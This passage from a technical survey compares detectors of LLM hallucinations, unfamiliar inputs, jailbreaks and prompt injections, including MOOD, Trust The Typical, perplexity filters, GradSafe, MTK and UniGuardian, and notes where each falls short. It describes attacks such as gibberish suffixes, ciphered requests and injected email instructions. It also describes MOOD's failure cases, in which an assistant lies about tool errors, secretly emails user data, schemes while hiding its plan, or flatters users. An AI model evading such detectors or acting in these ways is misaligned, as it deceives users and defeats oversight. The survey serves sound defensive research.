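The detectors rank differently in mathematics and code. In mathematics, MIND did best on the Llama models, self-evaluation on Qwen3 8B, and length-normalised entropy on Qwen3 14B. In code, EigenScore did best on Llama 3.1 8B and self-evaluation on two other models. But one of the two code datasets has only 33 test examples, and SAPLMA's interval on that dataset ran from 0.56 to 0.94 for Llama 3.2 3B.

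All the detectors did poorly on summaries. On XSum, a set of news articles that the models had to summarize, the best detector for each model had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.70. Perplexity reached at most 0.64, and SAPLMA at most 0.67, despite being trained.

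## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs a sample of normal text (the reference set) and a way to measure how far a new text is from it.

### Choosing the reference set

A company with a narrow service, such as a helpdesk, can draw its reference set from past conversations. Researchers who want to cover general use rely on public collections of harmless prompts. They then fit the detector to one part of the texts and set the threshold on another. A detector usually scores the texts it was fitted to as more familiar than new texts of the same kind, so a threshold based on the fitted texts would cause too many false alarms.

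The reference set can be fairly small, but its contents matter more than its size. The detector that Ganguly and colleagues built for *Trust The Typical* reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with 1,000 safe prompts. They also tried HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They used the preferred answers as the reference and treated the rejected ones as abnormal. Every detector they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. The preferred answers included lists of profanities, and the two answers in a pair sometimes differed by a single word, so the "abnormal" text differed little from the reference.

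### Likelihood and its paradox

The most direct approach is to fit a probability model to the reference set and treat improbable text as abnormal, but this can fail badly. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found the same paradox with text in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. Their normal texts were newsgroup posts, and their unfamiliar ones were sentences from film reviews. Using the likelihood from Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.008, so the unfamiliar text nearly always had the higher likelihood. They attributed this to length, since the posts were much longer.

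Perplexity averages over tokens, so it should remove most of this effect, but the paradox has another cause that averaging doesn't fix. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, yet almost every sequence tossed will have about 600 heads, because there are many more sequences of that kind. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would therefore not flag 1,000 heads. Similarly, a sentence repeated a hundred times can have a very low perplexity, although few users would send it.

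Information theorists call the sequences that tend to occur the typical set. One remedy is to flag inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood.

### Likelihood ratios between two models

Another remedy is to compare two models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues take a base model, which has learned from text of all kinds, and a copy of it with further training on the reference set. The score is

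score(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x)

Suppose the reference set consists of legal documents. A long contract has a log probability of −1,000 under the base model and −800 under the tuned one, while a short recipe has −150 and −165. The log ratio of base to tuned probability is −200 for the contract and +15 for the recipe, so it correctly ranks the recipe as more abnormal. The tuned model alone would rank them the other way, because it gives the recipe a far higher probability. Most of the effect of length cancels in the ratio because a longer text has a lower probability under both models.

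The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives a theoretical reason to use a ratio. If we knew the exact distributions of normal and abnormal text, no other score could catch more abnormal cases at the same false positive rate (FPR). In practice, the base model is a stand-in for abnormal text. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that abnormal text is a random string of characters, which poorly describes what most users send.

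The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. No detector in it learned from unfamiliar examples.

| Normal text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Five kinds of voice command (SNIPS) | Two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests of 150 kinds (CLINC150) | Requests of other kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
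| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio did worse on text messages. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words to get past filters. The base model also assigns these misspellings a low probability, so the ratio cancels some of the signal that would have helped identify the spam. A ratio works best when the abnormal text is ordinary language on a different topic.

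Short questions are also difficult because their few tokens provide little evidence. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned for mathematics, the ratio separated general yes-or-no questions from maths problems with an AUROC of only 0.13. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore had the tuned model answer each question and scored the answer. For example, when asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath calculated that 60% of the states have them and answered "30". The ratio for the answer, given the question, had an AUROC of 0.75. For a model tuned on law, the same score had an AUROC of only 0.13 on the same general questions, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.89. An operator would need some out-of-distribution examples to choose between the two scores.

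Others compare models this way to keep a chatbot on its subject, a problem that *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) calls domain certification. Its algorithm, VALID, offers a formal guarantee but relies on a guide model trained from scratch on text about the permitted subject. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that such a model has learned too little to generalize well, so they start from a pretrained one.

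### Mahalanobis distance

Many detectors measure distances between vectors rather than probabilities of text. Each vector might be a hidden state of the language model or an embedding from a text encoder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

The obvious measure is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the average of the reference vectors. But this ignores the fact that normal texts vary more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If μ is the mean of the reference vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, the distance of a new vector x is

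D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Take a two-dimensional case with the mean at (0, 0), a variance of 9 horizontally, a variance of 1 vertically, and no correlation between the two. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3. Their Mahalanobis distances are

- for (3, 0): √(3²/9) = 1
- for (0, 3): √(3²/1) = 3

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, but the second is three away, and few normal texts would be that far out. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944 and Euclidean distance 0.733.

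The method has done well when the unfamiliar text is about a different subject. Researchers had usually trained a model further on the reference data before measuring distances, but Uppaal, Hu and Li found in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) that distances in a pretrained model worked better without this step. In most of their tests, they could catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts with no false alarms. If the reference texts are labelled by category, a detector can also measure the distance to each category's mean. On CLINC150, a detector that did this with the 150 categories reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.917 for the likelihood ratio.

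Ranking texts by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by likelihood under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution fitted to the reference vectors, so the same paradox applies. The mean gets a distance of zero even if no real text lies there. Ganguly and colleagues found that the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts, each a list of 1,024 numbers, formed a hollow shell around their mean. A text near the centre would be unusual but would get a low score.

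This might help explain some very poor results. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 in their tests on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, which means the harmful prompts tended to be closer to the mean than the safe ones. AdvBench prompts are short and similar to each other, while the safe prompts covered many subjects and styles.

### Two Gaussians and the model's answer

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) also uses a ratio, but applies it to vectors, each of which joins the embedding of a prompt to the embedding of its answer. It fits one Gaussian to the vectors of abnormal examples and another to those of normal ones, and scores a new case by the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. To create the examples, Llama 3 is given a label such as "harmful or illegal", writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't, and then answers them all.

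The answer can resolve an ambiguity in the prompt. "How can I kill a child" might be a violent request or a question about ending a child process (a program that another program has started). An answer full of operating system commands shows that the question was about a process.

With only 200 examples per class, Tint can't estimate a full covariance matrix, which would have more than eight million entries. A version that used a full matrix was useless. PROOD keeps only the variance of each number and the covariance between matching positions in the prompt and the answer, and assumes everything else is uncorrelated.

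PROOD's AUROC was 0.991 for requests that need a tool the model lacks, such as a live weather report, and 0.979 on AdvBench. In both tests, the normal prompts came from a different dataset than the abnormal ones. PROOD's lead over other methods is hard to judge because some of the figures for those methods can't be right. For example, the reported figures for COOD on AdvBench are an AUROC of 0.821 and a false alarm rate of 7.8% when it catches 95% of abnormal prompts. But with those two rates, its AUROC would have to be at least 0.95 × 0.922 = 0.876.

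The score measures whether a case resembles a named category, although Tint describes this as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It can separate harmful requests from merely odd ones, which a distance from normal text can't do by itself. However, someone has to think of each category in advance.

### Nearest neighbours

A single Gaussian fits poorly when in-distribution text forms several clusters. Suppose half of a service's questions are about cooking and half are about tax, and on some scale the cooking questions cluster tightly around −10 and the tax questions around +10. The mean is 0, so a question at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although nobody asks anything like it.

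A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the k-th closest reference text, where k is a small number such as 5. This distance is about 10 for a question at 0 and close to zero for a new question about tax. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it requires storing all the reference vectors and searching them for every new text.

Distances between neighbours also depend on how crowded a region is. A gap of 0.3 may be large among thousands of similar cooking questions but small among a handful of questions about medieval law. *Trust The Typical* tries to correct for this.

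### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues turn each prompt into three embeddings, using the text encoders Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. For each encoder, they draw a ball around every reference prompt that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The balls are small where normal prompts are crowded and large where they are sparse. They draw a similar ball around each test prompt, which reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other *test* prompts. Four numbers then describe the test prompt:

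- whether it lies inside any reference prompt's ball
- how many reference balls contain it, divided by k times the number of reference prompts
- what share of the reference prompts lie inside its own ball
- whether its own ball contains any reference prompt at all

Using three encoders gives twelve numbers per prompt. The last step is to fit a model to these numbers for safe prompts only. A new prompt's score is how poorly it fits that model. Ganguly and colleagues tried a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe examples. The table gives results for the support vector machine.

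| Harmful test set | AUROC | Reported FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |

The last column probably shows the share of harmful prompts missed when 5% of safe prompts raise an alarm. Ganguly and colleagues describe it as the share of safe prompts that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, but their numbers fit the first reading better. In one test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, they report a rate of 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46, while no whole number of prompts out of 250 gives that rate. The rates for several other test sets also match whole numbers of harmful prompts. For OffensEval,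 this reading would mean that the detector catches 98% of offensive posts.

The detector outperformed nearly all the methods it was compared with on hate speech and toxic comments, although Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, did slightly better on Civil Comments. Its results on attacks were much weaker. On HarmBench, its AUROC was 0.810, compared with 0.889 for a version of the guard model Llama Guard 3 that outputs probabilities.

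In all these tests, the safe prompts came from different datasets than the harmful ones. Ganguly and colleagues took the safe prompts from their usual collections even for WildGuardMix, which has harmless prompts of its own. The safe prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval and Davidson consist of social media posts, so a detector could separate them by style without detecting offensive content. The results don't show how much of the AUROC comes from style, but testing the detectors on harmless social media posts would help to find out.

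OR-Bench provides a fairer comparison because the safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. The safe prompts touch on sensitive subjects, and the harmful ones are prompts a model should refuse. The AUROC was still good at 0.934, but DuoGuard, a small guard model, reached 0.931 without being fitted to OR-Bench's safe prompts.

A deployed version might also do worse because two of the four numbers depend on the other prompts in the test batch. In a test set full of hate speech, each hateful message is close to others like it, so its ball is small and contains few reference prompts. A lone hateful message in ordinary traffic would have a larger ball. In a separate experiment that used only the other two numbers, AUROCs fell from about 0.997 or higher to between 0.949 and 0.967, and the reported FPR rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%.

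### MOOD

Testing whether a detector can catch new failures is difficult because companies train their guard models on huge collections of known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately limited dataset and tested them on failures they had left out. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

The training set for the guard models has 85,164 conversations. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from HH-RLHF, had a language model write answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used a second model to sort the conversations into safe and unsafe. The seven test sets contain failures of other kinds:

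- *Jailbreaks:* the user disguises a harmful request, for example in a simple cipher.
- *Lies about tools:* a call to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- *Hidden tool calls:* asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant first emails the user's data to someone without mentioning it.
- *Insecure code:* the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
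- *Scheming:* the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to hide it.
- *Extreme sycophancy:* the assistant showers the user with praise instead of giving an honest answer.
- *Controlling advice:* the assistant subtly steers the user towards self-destructive behaviour.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to check that the guard model's training conversations lacked these failures. It found matches in 0.3% to 7.8% of the conversations, depending on the failure, but they judged most of the matches to be mistakes. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so neither would be enough to distinguish them.

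They then combined a guard model with OOD detectors:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, without using any examples of the new failures. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR), or recall, for Gemma 2 9B with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
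|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

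The means include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven new failures alone, the means are lower, at 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%, but the improvement is slightly larger. Much of the improvement comes from jailbreaks. None of the methods tested on this model, including several not shown here, detected as many as 20% of the conversations in either tool set or the insecure code set.

The size of the gain also depends on the false alarm limit. At 0.5%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised mean recall by only about one point, from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 2%, it rose by twelve points, from 44.1% to 56.3%. (The same comparison gives 43.1% instead of 44.8% for the 1% limit, a discrepancy that Feng and colleagues don't explain.)

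Their claim that a small model with OOD detection can match a guard model 20 times as large holds for Qwen2.5 but not for Gemma 2. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with both detectors had a mean recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The smallest Gemma 2 model with both detectors reached 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the largest guard model alone.

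Mahalanobis distance worked best on the guard model's hidden state for the last token. Averaging over all the tokens reduced mean recall from 44.8% to 39.3%, barely above the guard model alone. *AP-OOD*, another detector for text, also replaces simple averaging with a method that uses information from individual tokens. Using the original pretrained model instead of the guard model reduced recall to 39.4%. This seems to contradict Uppaal, Hu and Li, but they were detecting changes of subject, which pretrained models already represent well. In MOOD, many conversations are on familiar subjects and only the assistant's behaviour is new, so training on safety may bring out the relevant differences.

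Training on more kinds of failure is an alternative to OOD detection. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on six of the seven new failures and tested it on the one left out. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% when the held-out failure was scheming, but reached only 1.9% when it was insecure code.

### Unfamiliar and harmful

On the 500 harmless Swahili conversations in MOOD, adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard model raised the false positive rate from zero to 98.4%, while adding perplexity instead raised it to 10.9%.

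The combination with Mahalanobis distance flagged 64.7% of jailbreaks and 2.7% of the lies about tools. It was much more likely to flag a harmless joke in Swahili than an assistant's lie about an error, because the reference set contained nothing similar to Swahili, whereas a lie about a playlist can look like any other message about a playlist.

Feng and colleagues fixed this by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data for the Mahalanobis distance. The false positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and mean recall stayed at 44.8%. Changing the threshold can't fix the problem, because any threshold low enough to catch the lies would also flag the Swahili conversations.

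The two-dimensional example helps explain why so few examples can be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 reference points, with a vertical variance of 1, and we add 20 points at (0, 30). The vertical variance rises to about 18, and the Mahalanobis distance of a new point at (0, 30) falls from 30 to about 7. But the distance of a point at (0, 3) also falls, from 3 to about 0.6. Adding examples in one direction makes everything in that direction look more normal, whether or not it is harmless.

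MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the detector would still catch them. After the update, the detector would have to rely more on the guard model, which was trained on English. An operator who adds a new language to the reference set should therefore also test the detector on harmful conversations in that language.

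## Detecting adversarial inputs

Programs that search automatically for jailbreaks often add a string of unrelated words and symbols to a harmful request. These strings are easy to recognise because they have a very high perplexity. Other attacks are written in ordinary prose, so researchers also look for signs of an attack inside the model and in its subsequent behaviour.

### Perplexity filters

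In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity filters. One uses the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other splits the prompt into short windows and uses the highest perplexity of any window.

Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens, each with a negative log probability of 3 nats, and 20 odd ones at 8 nats each. The average is

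(100 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 120 = 3.83 nats

which gives a perplexity of e^3.83, or about 46. The ordinary part alone has a perplexity of about 20, and a harmless prompt could easily reach 46. But a window over the odd part has a perplexity of e^8, or about 2,980. If the prompt had 1,000 ordinary tokens, its overall perplexity would be only 22, while that of the window would be unchanged.

A long text also has more windows, so it is more likely to contain an unusual one by chance. A threshold set on short prompts may therefore cause too many false alarms on long ones.

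Jain and colleagues tested two perplexity filters, one that scores the whole prompt and one that scores windows of 10 tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, so that only the added strings would be flagged. Both filters caught nearly all the gibberish attacks on five models. The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. This may be because AdvBench prompts are short and alike, so even the highest perplexity among them is fairly low. Jain and colleagues consider blocking one harmless prompt in ten untenable, but suggest that a filter could pass suspicious prompts on to other checks.

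*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) tested a perplexity filter on malicious instructions hidden in emails. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of the unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the attacks from two other programs, which write natural language. The percentages may be based on very few attacks (68.75% is 11 out of 16), but catching none of the natural-language attacks is what one would expect if they are no more surprising than ordinary email.

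Shi and colleagues warn that code, mathematics and web addresses naturally have high perplexity, so a perplexity filter may flag them too. A threshold that works for email could flag so much ordinary code that it would be useless for a programming assistant.

Perplexity can rank attacks as more normal than harmless text. In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) added the same plain English instruction to half the texts in collections of film reviews, questions and text messages. Perplexity's AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.28. The instruction was fluent, so it probably lowered the average surprise of short, informal texts.

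### Gradients and refusal words

A model trained to refuse harmful requests gives a low probability to agreeing to them. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's weights would affect the probability of that answer. For harmful prompts, the gradients are similar in certain parts of the model, presumably because agreeing to any of them would mean undoing the same safety training.

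To find these parts, Xie and colleagues used two harmful and two harmless prompts. They cut the gradients of Llama 2 7B into about 2.5 million slices and averaged the two harmful gradients to get a reference for each slice. They compared each prompt's gradient slices with the references by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A slice where the harmful prompts have an average similarity of 0.9 and the harmless ones −0.3, for example, has a gap of 1.2. GradSafe keeps slices with a gap above 1, and a new prompt's score is its average similarity to the reference over those slices.

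The cut-off needs to be high because each harmful prompt's gradient makes up half of the average it is compared with. Two unrelated gradients of equal length, at right angles to each other, would each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average, so a gap of 0.7 could appear without any shared pattern.

On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, GradSafe caught 95% of the harmful prompts with a precision of 86%. Llama Guard, a guard model built on Llama 2, caught 83% with a precision of 81%. GradSafe largely stopped working on a version of Llama 2 without safety training, which supports the explanation that GradSafe detects a conflict with that training. However, Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so a good result on harmful requests doesn't show that GradSafe can recognise disguised harmful requests.

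In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) look for signs of refusal in the hidden states of models that accept images as well as text. They first list words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". At each layer, they take the hidden state of the prompt's last token, skip the remaining layers and apply the model's final step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then use cosine similarity to compare these scores with a list that has a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for everything else.

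The method uses six harmful and six harmless examples to find the layers where this similarity differs most between the two groups. For one version of LLaVA, these were layers 16 to 29. The detector's score is the area under the curve of similarity across these layers, not the area under the ROC curve.

A refusal signal can appear in the middle layers and fade before the model answers, so the detector may catch a jailbreak even if the model complies with it. But Jiang and colleagues also found that the signal was weaker and peaked later for jailbreaks than for direct harmful requests.

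On XSTest, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.868 with LLaVA, compared with 0.714 for GradSafe and 0.610 for perplexity. It reached 0.997 on one set of image attacks, but some of that separation may come from the type of image, because many of the attacks were pictures of text while the harmless images came from a general test of visual skills.

### Neighbours at each layer

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector that tracks which known prompts a new prompt resembles as it passes through the model. MTK compares the new prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign prompts.

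If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If three malicious prompts are closer than any benign one, the benign prompts' ranks are 4 to 13 and the average is 8.5. Repeating this at every layer gives a list of averages, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call a trajectory.

An isolation forest, trained only on the trajectories of benign prompts, then scores the trajectory. It repeatedly splits a dataset at random values and gives high scores to cases that end up alone after only a few splits.

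MTK is based on the idea that a jailbreak should resemble malicious prompts at some layers and benign ones at others, because it contains a harmful request but gets an answer as a benign prompt would. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found an exception in SAA, an attack that adds a suffix to a request. On three of the four models they tested, fewer malicious prompts ranked ahead of the nearest benign ones for SAA prompts than for harmless prompts. MTK still separated SAA from harmless prompts on those three models, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. The score therefore measures how unusual a prompt's trajectory is rather than how malicious the prompt is.

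Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested the detectors on harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. MTK detected 95% of attacks and flagged 2% of the harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 9% for GradSafe and 55% for SelfDefend, which uses another language model to judge the prompt.

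MTK had an advantage in this comparison because a quarter of its benign reference prompts were of this kind. When the researchers added similar examples to the other detectors' training data, the false positive rate fell to 8% for GradSafe and 26% for SelfDefend. The examples help some detectors, but they don't explain all of MTK's lead.

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, using learned weights. Tehabsim and colleagues trained one on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts, using a single layer of each model. They compared it with other detectors on twelve types of jailbreak, and the table shows each detector's average AUROC across those types.

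| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.889 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.786 | 0.806 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 0.591 | 0.626 | 0.930 |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.521 |

The probe came close to MTK on most models, although the probe is much simpler. The comparison probably overstates MTK's performance, because MTK's published random seeds gave its best average AUROC in about 50 runs on three of the models and its second best on Llama 2.

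HiddenDetect may have done poorly on Llama 3 and Mistral because of the choice of layers. Tehabsim and colleagues used layers 16 to 29 on every model, the range Jiang and colleagues had found for a version of LLaVA built on Vicuna. HiddenDetect did well on Vicuna and on Llama 2, from which Vicuna was developed.

Perplexity has a low average AUROC because it detects only some attacks. Its AUROC on SAA was 1.000 for every model except Vicuna. Attackers who know how a detector works can adapt to it, so any score on a fixed set of attacks is an upper estimate of how well the detector would do against them.

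Probes also need very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that use every layer to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were competitive with separately trained classifiers when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. For Gemma 3 27B, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model needs roughly two per weight, or 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation. The probes performed worse when they used fewer layers.

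### Guard models

Meta trained the original Llama Guard to write "safe" or "unsafe", using about 10,000 prompts and responses. Xie and colleagues used the probability it assigned to "unsafe" as a score.

Most guard models can check both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and many also name the type of harm. According to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), WildGuard labels whether an answer is a refusal, and Llama Guard 4 accepts images. *TRACE* (2026) describes newer guard models, such as Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, that let operators supply their own list of risks.

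*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes a set-up in which a second language model, the guard, checks the first model's answer. The user gets the answer if the guard labels it safe and a fixed refusal otherwise. Running two language models for each answer may be too much for a phone.

Some guard models have a third label for borderline cases. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes one with a "defensive" variant that treats "needs caution" as unsafe and a "permissive" variant that treats it as safe. Choosing between the variants is a coarse way to choose a threshold.

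Guard models may do much worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers ten guard models and reports a gap of 57.2 percentage points. Two of the ten sometimes wrote harmful content, such as disinformation articles, instead of classifying the prompt.

A guard model is also limited to the kinds of harm it was trained to recognise. Forwarding an email is harmless in itself, so an injected instruction to forward one may not fit any of the guard's categories, even if the user never wanted the email forwarded.

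### Checking what tools return

An agent, a language model that can use tools, reads a lot of text that its user didn't write. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million weights, can check this text for injected instructions. In the set-up in *RAISED* (2026), it scores each tool output before the agent reads it. If the output looks like an attack, a notice replaces all of it, so the agent also loses any useful information in the output.

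False alarms can therefore stop an agent from completing safe tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returned only the message "Password updated." Another classifier, PIGuard, gave this message an injection score of 1.00, and an agent that dropped it would have failed a safe task.

Probes are faster than detectors based on a full language model, which take about a second per item. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products. It also cites AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 for such probes, although cues such as the text's position in the conversation can give similar scores.

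Shi and colleagues also tried language models as detectors. One, ShieldGemma, is normally used to moderate harmful content. They gave it the whole prompt, including the retrieved email, and used it to classify whether the prompt contained an injection. It caught 96% to 98% of attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but also flagged 31% of harmless emails. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it flagged 82% of harmless emails. The harmless emails were spam, and Shi and colleagues suspect that ShieldGemma flagged them because spam resembles the harmful content it was trained to find. In another test, Gemini checked its own input for injections. It caught between 23% and 82% of attacks, depending on which of three descriptions of an injection it was given.

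Their strongest classifier compared the user's request with the action the agent was about to take, without seeing the email. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tried to send an email, the classifier flagged the action. This method can miss an injected action that resembles the request, and it may flag a legitimate step that looks unrelated.

*ActGuard* (2026) also checks the agent's actions, because a tool's output can contain legitimate instructions the agent needs to follow. At each step, the agent lists the tools it would plausibly use next. If it then picks an unlisted tool, ActGuard searches earlier tool outputs for text that could explain the choice. If the tool is on the list, ActGuard checks where details such as addresses and commands came from, since an attacker may have changed only those.

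### UniGuardian: masking parts of the prompt

Lin and colleagues designed UniGuardian to detect prompt injections, backdoors and small changes to a text that mislead the model. In each case, the prompt contains what they call a trigger, which makes the model do what the attacker wants. Masking an important part of the trigger should therefore change the model's behaviour more than masking other words.

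UniGuardian has the model answer the prompt, then makes copies of the prompt with random words masked. By default, a 50-word prompt gets 100 copies with about three masked words each. For each copy, UniGuardian measures how much the model's next-token scores change across the original answer. It converts each change into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average change across all copies. The highest z-score is the prompt's suspicion score.

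Suppose there are ten copies, nine with a shift of 0.01 and one with a shift of 0.11. The average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the suspicion score is (0.11 − 0.02)/0.03 = 3. If every shift were ten times as large, the score would still be 3, because it measures whether a few words matter much more than the others. This can also be true of harmless prompts. For example, masking the word "not" may reverse an instruction.

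The number of copies also limits the z-score, to 3 with ten copies and almost 10 with 100. An injected instruction makes a prompt longer, and longer prompts get more copies, so length may explain some of UniGuardian's results. But Lin and colleagues report that detection stays strong with few copies, which suggests that length isn't the main reason.

On models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights, UniGuardian had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.90 for prompt injections and jailbreaks, 0.94 or higher for backdoors, and 0.75 to 0.81 for small changes that made the model misclassify a text. It had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset for injections and jailbreaks.

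Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUROC close to 0.50 in most of these tests. In several of them, the injected instruction was to write a letter of apology, which isn't harmful content. Lin and colleagues note that an AUROC of 0.50 computed from yes-or-no verdicts means the verdicts were useless for this task, but it doesn't measure how well the guard model's probabilities would have ranked the prompts.

UniGuardian needs the model's raw token scores, so it is mainly useful to the company that runs the model. The masked copies also take extra computation, but running them alongside the answer instead of afterwards cut the time per prompt by more than half.

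Lin and colleagues kept only the attacks that made the model produce the attacker's intended output. Their AUROC is therefore the chance that a random *successful* attack scores above a random clean prompt. Failed attacks would probably score lower, because the model isn't following the trigger and masking the trigger has less effect. If the AUROC were 0.80 for successful attacks and 0.50 for failed ones, and half of all attempts failed, the AUROC for all attempts would be 0.65. An operator who wants to identify attackers as well as block successful attacks needs the figure for all attempts. The filtering also gives each model its own set of positives, so a difference in AUROC between two models may partly reflect which attacks worked on them.

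## One method for several kinds of abnormality

A company that wants to catch false answers, unfamiliar inputs and attacks may end up running three detectors, each with its own training examples and threshold. Several papers propose a single method instead. This can mean one procedure that researchers refit with new data for each task, in which case the company would still need three detectors. It can also mean one fitted detector whose score rises for every kind of abnormality, which would replace all three.

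### One distance for two problems

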